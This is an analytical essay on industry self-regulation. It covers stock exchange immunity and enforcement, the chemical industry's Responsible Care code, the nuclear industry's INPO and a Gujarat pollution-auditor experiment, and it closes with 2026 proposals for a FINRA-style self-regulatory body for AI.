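US courts have given self-regulatory organizations absolute immunity from private damages claims over their regulatory work. The courts reason that an exchange doing a job the SEC would otherwise do should have the same protection as the SEC. Without immunity, any trader an exchange suspended could sue, and staff might hesitate to suspend anyone.

The protection also covers failure to act. Investors sued the NYSE over the specialists' trading, but a federal appeals court held that the exchange was immune from claims that it had failed to police the specialists (*In re NYSE Specialists Securities Litigation*, 2007). Investors could still pursue the specialist firms.

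An exchange's immunity from lawsuits depends on what it was doing, not on who owns it, so exchanges kept their immunity when they became shareholder-owned companies. Immunity doesn't cover ordinary business. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), an appeals court let an investor sue over advertisements in which Nasdaq had promoted shares in WorldCom, a telephone company that later collapsed. In *City of Providence v. BATS* (2017), another appeals court let investors sue several exchanges over the fast data feeds and other services they sold to high-speed traders.

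Immunity from private lawsuits removes one of the main ways that harm to customers becomes a loss for the platform. An exchange that fails to police its members still risks SEC penalties and the loss of customers, but it owes the victims nothing. The NYSE's $20 million audit fund was equal to about 13% of the harm to customers, and none of it went to them. Immunity makes more sense where a public agency inspects the exchange closely enough to replace the missing lawsuits. The SEC had not inspected the NYSE that closely before 2002. Immunity also gives an exchange a reason to describe a commercial decision as a regulatory one.

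### What these cases can show about ownership

The NASD and NYSE cases show that member ownership or not-for-profit status isn't enough to make an exchange enforce its rules. They also show that enforcement can be weak without an order to go easy on anyone. At the NYSE, a high threshold, a one-day sample and a habit of citing the easier rule were enough to weaken it.

These cases can't show which kind of owner enforces better, because the public learns only about the failures that someone discovers. Suppose member-owned exchanges had ten serious failures and for-profit exchanges had five, and the SEC discovered three in each group. Their public records would look equally bad, although the member-owned exchanges had failed twice as often. The SEC's attention did vary. Between 1980 and 1992 it brought only four cases against self-regulatory organizations, and before 1975 it had few powers to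 bring any.

Many other things changed along with ownership. Computers replaced most of the trading floor, which removed some of the specialists' opportunities for misconduct and made trades easier to reconstruct. FINRA took over regulatory work that exchanges had done themselves. A fall in one type of misconduct after 2006 could have come from any of these changes.

A fairer test would compare one exchange's enforcement of the same rule before and after it converted with enforcement over the same years at an exchange that didn't convert. The most useful figures would be the share of alerts that staff reviewed, the share they referred and the penalties that followed. The NYSE's figures for 1999 to 2002 are public because the SEC investigated the exchange, and exchanges that haven't been investigated have little reason to publish theirs.

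## Oversight of listed companies after exchanges became for-profit

Exchanges police the companies they list as well as the brokers who trade on them. A listed company typically has to publish its accounts on time, keep its share price above a minimum and appoint some directors from outside the business. It also pays the exchange a listing fee, so the exchange loses income when it expels a company.

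Exchanges converted to for-profit ownership (demutualized) in different years, and some never did, so researchers can compare oversight before and after conversion. *Regulation takes a back seat to business concerns* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison across countries and found that monitoring of listed companies declined after demutualization, but only where public regulation was weak. *Demutualization and customer protection at self-regulatory financial exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2011) predicted that a profit motive can strengthen enforcement, but that prediction concerned brokers who cheat their customers, so the 2025 finding doesn't refute it.

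### How the study matched exchanges and companies

Converting an exchange to a for-profit company changes little if the brokers swap their memberships for shares and sell none of them. In *The Effect of Stock Exchange Demutualization on Liquidity and Transparency of Listed Firms*, an earlier summary of the research, Huang, Kim and colleagues therefore treat an exchange as truly demutualized only if it went public and gained many shareholders who were not brokers. Their comparison group contains exchanges that stayed mutual and exchanges that converted without meeting both conditions.

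The study matched the two groups of exchanges on economic development, regulatory environment, market size and trading activity. It then matched individual companies by industry and market value, using figures from the year before the conversion. For example, a mid-sized bank on an exchange about to convert might be paired with a mid-sized bank on a similar exchange that wasn't converting.

An invented example shows why the matched exchanges are needed. Suppose the share of companies with suspicious accounts rises from 10% to 14% on the converting exchanges after the conversion, and from 10% to 12% on the matched exchanges over the same years. Two of the four percentage points would probably have occurred anyway, perhaps because of a recession, so the conversion might explain the other two.

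Matching can't rule out other explanations, because exchanges don't convert at random. A government that lets its exchange go public may be rewriting its securities laws at the same time, or moving some of the exchange's duties to a public agency.

### What happened to companies' accounts

Exchanges seldom publish how closely they check companies, so the study looks for signs of manipulation in the companies' accounts. Several of these signs involve accruals, the income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but they depend on managers' estimates, which can be too optimistic.

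| Sign | What a company might be doing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother earnings | Hiding some profit in a good year to report it in a bad one | The business is stable |
| Higher total accruals | Recording sales that customers may never pay for | The company is growing and sells on credit |
| More profits just above zero | Turning a small loss into a small profit | The company really did break even |
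| More very large losses (a "big bath") | Writing off too much in one bad year so that later years look better | Something went badly wrong |

Huang and colleagues found more of the first three signs after demutualization than in the comparison group, and some evidence of the fourth. Their summary includes the direction of each change but not its size, so the decline could be anything from slight to serious.

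The change came from companies that were already listed, not from new ones, so lower entry standards don't explain it. A for-profit exchange could also earn more by admitting weaker companies, which would have made the average company's accounts worse even if the exchange supervised everyone as carefully as before.

The fourth sign is the hardest to interpret. *Who Guards the Gatekeepers?* (Haixin, 2026) reports that the published study found a fall in conservative loss reporting. Such reporting generally means admitting bad news promptly, but a company that promptly admits a large loss can look much the same in the accounts as one that exaggerates a loss.

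Huang and colleagues also found that trading suspensions became less common on demutualized exchanges. A suspension stops investors from trading a company's shares, so the exchange loses the fees on those trades. Fewer suspensions could mean that companies were behaving better, but that is hard to reconcile with the decline in the quality of their accounts. Weaker enforcement fits both findings. However, exchanges also suspend trading for reasons other than punishment, such as a pending announcement.

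Suspensions are a much more direct measure of an exchange's enforcement than the quality of accounts, because the exchange itself suspends companies. Accounts also depend on a company's own accountants, its auditor and often a public regulator. They could stay just as good after an exchange halved its monitoring staff if the auditors were strict, or deteriorate under a diligent exchange if the auditors became careless.

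### Why the decline appears only under weak regulators

In the published study, reporting quality fell only in countries with weak regulation. Strong regulators may have kept exchanges policing listed companies, as in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, where the threat of a government investigation leads the SRO to do the policing itself. Or exchanges may have cut back everywhere, with strong regulators catching what they missed. Companies' financial reports would look equally good in both cases, so the absence of a decline in well-regulated countries doesn't show that their exchanges kept policing.

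Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker oversight by either the exchange or the local regulator, so the exchange itself may not have become laxer. A regulator might relax its oversight after an exchange converts because it assumes that the exchange, as a modern listed company, can look after itself, or because the government wants the exchange to succeed as a new national champion.

In the earlier summary, the results also varied when Huang and colleagues left out certain exchanges. A few exchanges can account for an average decline. If eight exchanges stayed the same and two got worse by five points each, the average decline would be one point, and dropping those two would remove it. The strength of regulation may explain much of the variation among exchanges. But dividing them by strong and weak regulation leaves fewer in each group, so a few countries could affect the result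 even more.

Haixin, who compared exchanges' reporting guidance for a university project, connects the study with research by Krueger and colleagues. They examined rules in 65 countries that required companies to disclose environmental, social and governance information. The rules made shares easier to trade, and the effect was about three times as strong when a government institution imposed them as when an exchange did. Haixin concludes that exchanges are "structurally compromised". That may be too strong, since governments can also write stricter rules and back them with legal penalties, so even an exchange with no conflict of interest might have had less effect.

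### Cheaper trading and worse accounts

While companies' accounts were getting worse, their shares became easier to trade. Huang and colleagues found that liquidity improved on demutualized exchanges, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, trading volume and the number of days a share didn't trade. Abukari and Otchere (2020), in *Has stock exchange demutualization improved market quality?*, also found significant improvements after exchanges converted.

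Better reporting by companies normally makes their shares easier to trade, but Huang and colleagues think the gains in liquidity came from technology or other changes in how the exchanges operated.

Investors didn't all benefit equally. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares and sells them years later saves $50 if the gap between buying and selling prices narrows from 1% to 0.5%, but loses $200 if flattering company accounts led them to pay 2% too much. Someone who buys and sells the same amount every day saves $50 each time and may hardly care about the accounts. The frequent trader also pays far more in fees, so an exchange that earns by volume has more reason to narrow the gap than to check the accounts.

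Traders can also see the cost of each trade, but they may not learn for years that a company inflated its profits. An agent marketplace could likewise grow quickly by making agents faster or cheaper while its policing gets worse.

### What US exchanges enforced in 2019

Huang and colleagues infer enforcement from its results, but some enforcement is directly visible in US records. A US company must publicly disclose when its exchange notifies it of a breach or begins to delist it. For *Relational Enforcement of Stock Exchange Rules*, Min and Jin (2021) collected all 838 such disclosures from 2019 and interviewed practitioners about how exchanges handle breaches.

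Of the 838 cases described as enforcement actions, 239 were companies leaving voluntarily or moving to another exchange, and 73 were updates such as a longer deadline or a return to compliance. The other 526 were notices of a breach or of delisting (removal from the exchange).

| Type of breach | Notices of noncompliance | Notices of delisting |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical minimum, such as a $1 share price | 295 | 84 |
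| Late financial report | 54 | 10 |
| Corporate governance, such as too few independent directors | 60 | 1 |
| Other, such as bankruptcy or unpaid fees | 0 | 22 |

Nearly three-quarters of the notices concerned numerical minimums, which an exchange can check from prices and published accounts. Min and Jin point out that companies are often least to blame for these breaches, since a falling market can push a share price below $1. Exchanges may also care more about these breaches because thinly traded shares make the market worse. Governance breaches are harder to detect, and companies had reported 37 of the 61 themselves.

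An exchange can fine a broker, but its main formal sanctions against a listed company are a public reprimand and delisting. Exchanges issued only three reprimands in 2019, all to companies that had sold large blocks of new shares without the required shareholder vote. Delisting is so severe that exchanges try other measures first, starting with informal conversations.

Companies then get time to fix the problem, usually up to 18 months on the NYSE and often 180 days on Nasdaq. USA Technologies received its first notice from Nasdaq in October 2018 because its annual report was late. Nasdaq accepted the company's plan and set a deadline of March 2019, but decided in February that the company would miss it and moved to delist. The company appealed and got until September. It missed that deadline after failing to file another quarterly report on time or hold an annual meeting, and appealed again.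 Nasdaq delisted it in February 2020, 16 months after the first notice.

Leniency is sometimes reasonable. When an independent director dies, a company may break the rule on board membership through no fault of its own, and delisting it would hurt the shareholders whom the rule protects. But enforcement varied widely by type of breach. For every 100 notices of noncompliance, exchanges sent about 28 delisting notices over numerical minimums, 19 over late reports and fewer than two over governance. These ratios are approximate because some of the 2019 delistings followed notices from earlier years. Of the 117 companies that received a delisting notice, 41 remained listed.

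### Why companies obeyed anyway

Despite this mild enforcement, Min and Jin found no violations of the rules on independent directors among the companies in the S&P 1500, an index that covers about 90% of the value of the US stock market. Ten companies lacked an independent majority on their boards, but each was exempt because one shareholder or group controlled more than half of its votes.

Min and Jin attribute this to the long relationship between a company and its exchange. A company that expects to stay listed for decades may one day need the exchange to be patient, perhaps because its share price has collapsed. Following the rules and admitting mistakes now gives the exchange a reason to be patient later. The exchange wants companies that improve its reputation, and it can delist those that don't. That threat can deter companies even if the exchange hardly ever carries it out.

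Critics of for-profit exchanges worry that the NYSE and Nasdaq will relax their rules to win listings from each other. Min and Jin reply that the two compete mainly for good companies, and that listing bad ones damages the reputation that attracts them. They add that a company in trouble can't easily escape by switching exchanges, because both have similar standards. Min and Jin concede that fiercer competition could tempt exchanges to put short-term income ahead of reputation.

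They also consider three other explanations for the companies' good behaviour:

- **SEC disclosure rules.** Companies must tell investors which directors are independent, so a breach would be visible. But a company that openly admits to having too few doesn't break the SEC's rule. Investors may also struggle to challenge a false claim of independence. A Delaware court dismissed such a suit against the travel company Orbitz, partly because the NYSE had never indicated that Orbitz had broken its rules.
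- **Proxy advisers.** These firms tell large investors how to vote at shareholder meetings. The biggest, ISS, recommends voting against certain directors if a company has no separate committee for nominating new ones. Yet more than 10% of the Nasdaq companies in the sample had no such committee, which Nasdaq allows. These companies were willing to ignore ISS but not the exchange.
- **Good practice.** Companies might appoint independent directors because they think it makes for a better board. But of 232 companies that were exempt because they had a controlling shareholder, 71% lacked at least one of the features that the rules require of others.

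The last comparison is the most convincing evidence that the rules themselves matter. It is imperfect, because a controlling shareholder has an unusual reason to fill the board with allies. Min and Jin answer that companies controlled in practice by a shareholder with less than half of the votes aren't exempt, and comply much more often.

Min and Jin's explanation remains untested, however. If it is right, exchanges should give more time to companies with a good record, but Min and Jin don't check whether deadlines differ by record. The S&P 1500 also includes large companies, which are less likely than small ones to need leniency when their share price falls below $1. Many of them could comply with the rules easily, since boards with a majority of independent directors were already common before the exchanges required them in 2003.

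Compliance may also be less perfect than it appears, because whether a director counts as independent depends largely on what the director tells the company and what the company tells the exchange. A director with an undisclosed business deal would appear independent in Min and Jin's data. They acknowledge this, and also that their data show each board only around the time of its annual meeting.

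A long relationship is most likely to work as a deterrent when both sides are known and expect to deal with each other again. An API provider's large corporate customers fit this description quite well, unlike the people who uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub from new accounts.

Min and Jin's data come from a single year, long after the NYSE and Nasdaq became for-profit companies, so the data can't show whether the exchanges were stricter when members owned them.

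### Delisting when members owned the NYSE

Exchanges seem to have been patient with rule-breakers even before the NYSE became for-profit in 2006. *Down and Out in the Stock Market* (Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio, 2003) examines the companies that the NYSE forced out in 2002. It describes delisting for poor governance as rare even then, because exchanges preferred to negotiate.

Forty of the companies had failed the rule on minimum share prices. The NYSE delisted one of them, Mutual Risk Management, after a single day in breach, but let Bethlehem Steel stay listed for 154 trading days and Asia Pacific Wire & Cable for more than 215. The NYSE treated bankrupt companies even less consistently. It removed Global Crossing, a telecommunications company, the day after it filed for bankruptcy, but kept Enron listed for 30 trading days and Owens Corning for more than two years.

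Macey and colleagues concluded in their draft that the NYSE applied its rules inconsistently. In the abstract of the published version, Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio (2008) say only that delisting times "vary considerably". The milder wording seems fairer, because the NYSE's rules allowed for some of the variation. A company whose only problem was a low share price had six months (roughly 125 trading days) to fix it, and 27 of the 40 companies had also failed the minimum for total market value. But the six-month period doesn't explain the longest delays.

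If the exchange had been protecting its trading fees, it should have kept the biggest companies listed longest. Macey and colleagues found no sign of this for the share-price rule. Large companies spent an average of 49 days in breach of it and the others about 48, though the full sample contained only nine large companies. The researchers suspect that the exchange was ambivalent about its own rules.

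Delisting was very costly for investors, so there was reason to be ambivalent about it. The average share closed at $0.95 on its last day on the NYSE and at $0.48 on its first day on the Pink Sheets, a lightly regulated market where most of these companies ended up. The average gap between buying and selling prices rose from about 6% of the share price to 17%. Some of the fall in price probably reflects what investors inferred about the companies' prospects, but the wider gap made selling more expensive.

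The NYSE also lost business. On their first day of trading elsewhere, the nine largest companies traded an average of almost 11 million shares each, but their closing price averaged only $0.16. Across the whole sample, first-day trading averaged only a little over $500,000 per company.

Delisting counts alone don't show whether the NYSE became more lenient after it became for-profit. It forced out 63 companies in 2002, when members owned it, and companies disclosed only 26 involuntary delistings from it in 2019. But 2002 came after a stock market crash and a wave of corporate scandals, so many more companies would have fallen below the listing minimums. A useful comparison would need the number of companies in breach each year and how long the exchange waited before acting.

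Macey and colleagues suggest a milder sanction than delisting. The exchange could let a struggling company's shares keep trading but add an X to their symbol to warn investors, and reserve expulsion for fraud and other serious dangers. Min and Jin similarly propose tiers within an exchange, so that the exchange could demote a company and still supervise it. Once an exchange expels a company, it can no longer make that company follow any rules.

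By 2004, Britain and Germany had both moved the power to list and delist companies from the exchange to a public regulator. Macey and colleagues attribute this to concern about the incentives of profit-seeking exchanges. A regulator doesn't lose trading fees when it removes a heavily traded stock, but it still has to decide whether removal would hurt current shareholders more than it would protect future ones.

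## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and pollution auditing

Even a lenient stock exchange can expel a listed company. The US chemical industry's trade association could also expel members that ignored its safety and pollution code, but for years it never did. The nuclear power industry built a stricter system, backed by a federal agency. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors that measured factories' pollution, then measured the pollution again to find out which auditors had lied.

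### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

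The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on how much they could pollute. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result.

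The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was not entirely free to punish members more harshly, because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can agree to punish each other. AI companies that jointly blacklisted a developer might face the same legal limits.

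Supporters thought the programme could work without penalties. Executives would be embarrassed to fall behind their peers, and companies that had found good ways to cut pollution would teach the others. Sceptics expected free riding, since the whole industry bears much of the cost when self-regulation fails, as Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Suppose a company could spend $5 million to prevent a scandal that would cost each of 100 companies $1 million in lost trust. The industry would gain $95 million overall, but the company would lose $4 million, so it won't spend the money unless the others can force it to. Joining could also help a careless company by making it look like the careful ones.

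### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US factories report the toxic chemicals they release. Their data from 1987 to 1996 covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because total pounds would have been misleading. A pound of the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its industry and number of employees, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

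Companies that polluted heavily for their size and industry were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox accounted for permanent differences between companies, but few companies joined or left, which provided little data for that test.

King and Lenox also compared members and non-members with their own records from before 1990. Non-members' annual improvement in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in the early years, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The results are therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than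 that it did harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticize the data and the method. King and Lenox had estimated the size of some facilities from changes in production, which factories reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Companies that were struggling to reduce pollution may also have joined to get help, in which case a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was.

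To get around this second problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at the other plants each company owned. If local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care. That pressure shouldn't directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership. The method assumes that clean-up techniques don't spread between a company's plants. If they do, the programme would look better than it was.

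In their final analysis of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. An earlier version of their research estimated an increase of 7–9%, and only under some assumptions, so the exact figure is doubtful. But neither pair of researchers found that members reduced their pollution more than they would have outside the programme.

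### Accidents may be a different story

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. They examined 304 accidents at US chemical plants that each killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

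This estimate is less certain than it sounds. Members' plants had more accidents than others, with 1.6 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.1. The estimated reduction is relative to the 4.3 accidents that the model predicts members would have had without the programme. For that prediction, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran relied on the fact that the law required some companies to cut hazardous air pollutants, so those companies could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. If the equipment they installed also made their plants safer, the estimate would overstate the programme's effect. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think this unlikely, because the equipment cleans gases leaving a plant and doesn't prevent explosions. However, when they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

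If the programme did prevent accidents without reducing pollution, the reason could be that companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs. Toxic releases mostly affect people outside the plant, many of the chemicals in the register were unregulated, and cutting releases often means paying for new equipment. The codes may have drawn executives' attention to a problem that was already costing them money. A voluntary code for AI platforms might likewise do more about agents that lose customers' files than about agents that defraud strangers.

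### Outside auditors made no measurable difference

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and tracking its progress, but they don't hold it to any particular level of emissions.

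Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

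Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but their results count against the idea that any outside check is enough. A company can still set easy goals even if its procedure for setting them is excellent.

The association's own figures are more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of the reduction is due to the programme. During the period King and Lenox studied, toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, and members did not cut theirs faster than non-members.

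### Nuclear plants that depend on one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. US nuclear companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. By the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* in Oil & Gas Journal. People who run reactors know where operators are tempted to cut corners. The CBOE's investigators, by contrast, cleared optionsXpress without understanding the rule they were enforcing.

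INPO rates each nuclear plant and shows the ratings to the companies' chief executives when they meet. An executive whose plant has done badly then faces peers who understand the rating and have their own reasons to want it improved. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment at meetings, but its members graded themselves, so executives could avoid embarrassment by inflating their company's grade.

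Nuclear operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Insurers consider INPO's ratings when they set premiums, and a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, according to Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government nuclear regulators. He also cites the Price-Anderson Act, a US law that in effect makes nuclear plants insure each other. If an accident's costs exceed the damaged plant's own cover, the operators of the other reactors have to contribute. An extra $1 billion split evenly among 104 reactors would cost about $9.6 million per reactor, so every operator has a financial interest in how carefully the others behave.

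*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, which goes beyond insurance. Another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill saw the same danger for the oil industry, writing in its report that the industry's reputation and perhaps survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

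Yet chemical companies also shared a reputation, and that didn't lead them to enforce their code. King and Lenox suggest that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. Nuclear companies were less able to do this because a federal agency was also watching their plants.

### How much was the government's doing?

That agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. Rees has called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO can't license reactors or shut them down, and it normally keeps its assessments confidential. But King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

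Confidentiality makes it easier for operators to admit mistakes, and the possibility of disclosure makes it risky to ignore INPO's advice. This resembles DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which the threat of government enforcement makes a self-regulatory body stricter. But confidentiality also gives the public little way to check INPO's work, so if INPO became too lenient with its members, outsiders might not find out until something went wrong.

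Nobody can cleanly separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that almost all companies in a concentrated industry tend to join a programme at the same time, leaving no outsiders to compare with the members. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators would have learned something from the accident even if neither body had acted.

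The nuclear industry was also unusually easy to organize. Its 104 reactors belonged to 26 utilities, whereas King and Lenox's chemical data included about 1,500 companies. Government regulation limited competition between operators, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival. AI platforms compete much harder for customers than nuclear operators did.

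INPO's inspectors very probably found problems that government inspectors would have missed, and peers may have persuaded executives who would have resisted an official. But Rees's account covers one industry that always had a powerful regulator, so it can't show that INPO would have worked alone. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, suggested a version of INPO for oil companies, and Claims Journal reports that he wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

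### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The third case comes closest to a controlled test of who should pay the auditor. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

Plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. This incentive existed despite safeguards that seemed strict. An auditor caught filing a false report could lose its licence, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row.

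Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't even taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers privately that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment ran for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

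- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

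Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| Readings late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just below the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
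| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat checks found that 59% were.

Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The incentives therefore changed what the same firms were willing to report, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

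### Honest reports and cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

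The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many were still over the limit afterwards. These plants cut the most because they had the most to fear from honest audits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

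Because the first three changes began together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A better-paid auditor can go on inventing numbers if nobody checks them, and even with checks, one who still needs the plant's business has a reason to risk it.

Bonuses for accuracy began a year later, which gives some indication of their separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped just as the bonuses started, although actual pollution there seems to have been falling. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

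Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that auditors might eventually learn to collude with the engineers who check them, which a two-year experiment was unlikely to reveal. Some of the money in the central pool was raised for the study, so a permanent version would need another source, such as a compulsory charge on every plant, which plant owners would have reason to lobby against.

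An AI marketplace that chooses and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old system. Secret test agents run by an outside examiner would serve the same purpose as the repeat checks.

### Conditions for credible enforcement

King looks back on this kind of research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and says that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaign groups and on impartial checks. The three cases broadly agree, but support some conditions much better than others. The list starts with the best supported.

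- Detection must be independent of those policed. Gujarat provides strong evidence, because a randomized experiment cut false reports by about 80%. It tested a package, however, so it doesn't prove that random assignment or repeat checks would be enough alone. Responsible Care's experience with certification suggests that bringing in an outsider achieves little if the outsider checks procedures instead of results.
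- Sanctions must bite. Responsible Care had no real penalties, and researchers using different methods found no sign that it reduced members' pollution. In Gujarat, the plants that risked the harshest penalties made the biggest cuts. The evidence is fairly strong but indirect, since nobody has tested the same programme with and without penalties.
- A government backstop must stand behind the private body. INPO is the clearest example, but it is only one, and nobody can say how it would have done without the NRC. The finding that companies' accounts got worse after exchanges converted only where public regulators were weak points the same way. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants in both groups, so the experiment shows that honest reports can work alongside a government backstop, not what happens without one.
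- Those policed must not be able to cut the funding. This rests on one example, the central pool in Gujarat, which was part of the package. INPO is a partial exception because its members pay for it. A plant that withdrew its money in protest would probably lose its insurance, though, so INPO's funding may be safer than it looks.
- Members must suffer from one another's failures. Only INPO supports this condition, and the chemical industry shows that it isn't sufficient. Shared losses give companies a reason to set up a policing body and to want their rivals to obey it. Each company still gains by cutting corners itself unless the body can catch and punish it.

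## The proposal for a FINRA-style body for AI

During 2026, AI executives and US officials took up the idea of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI, usually with FINRA as the model. Unlike Responsible Care, FINRA has mandatory membership for brokers and can be overruled by a government agency. Most proposals would have the new body test models before release. That would cover the few companies that build the most advanced models but hardly affect the marketplaces and hosts through which people run agents.

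### From an article to a White House task force

Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, made the case for a FINRA-style body in April in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas argues that a company that is careful alone loses customers, because longer testing delays its releases. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead". If every company had to follow the same rules, none would lose business by following them.

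Companies gained another reason to want fixed rules in June, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models and had OpenAI make significant changes to its Sol model before releasing it. The export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The same month, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google's framework adopted the FINRA structure, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

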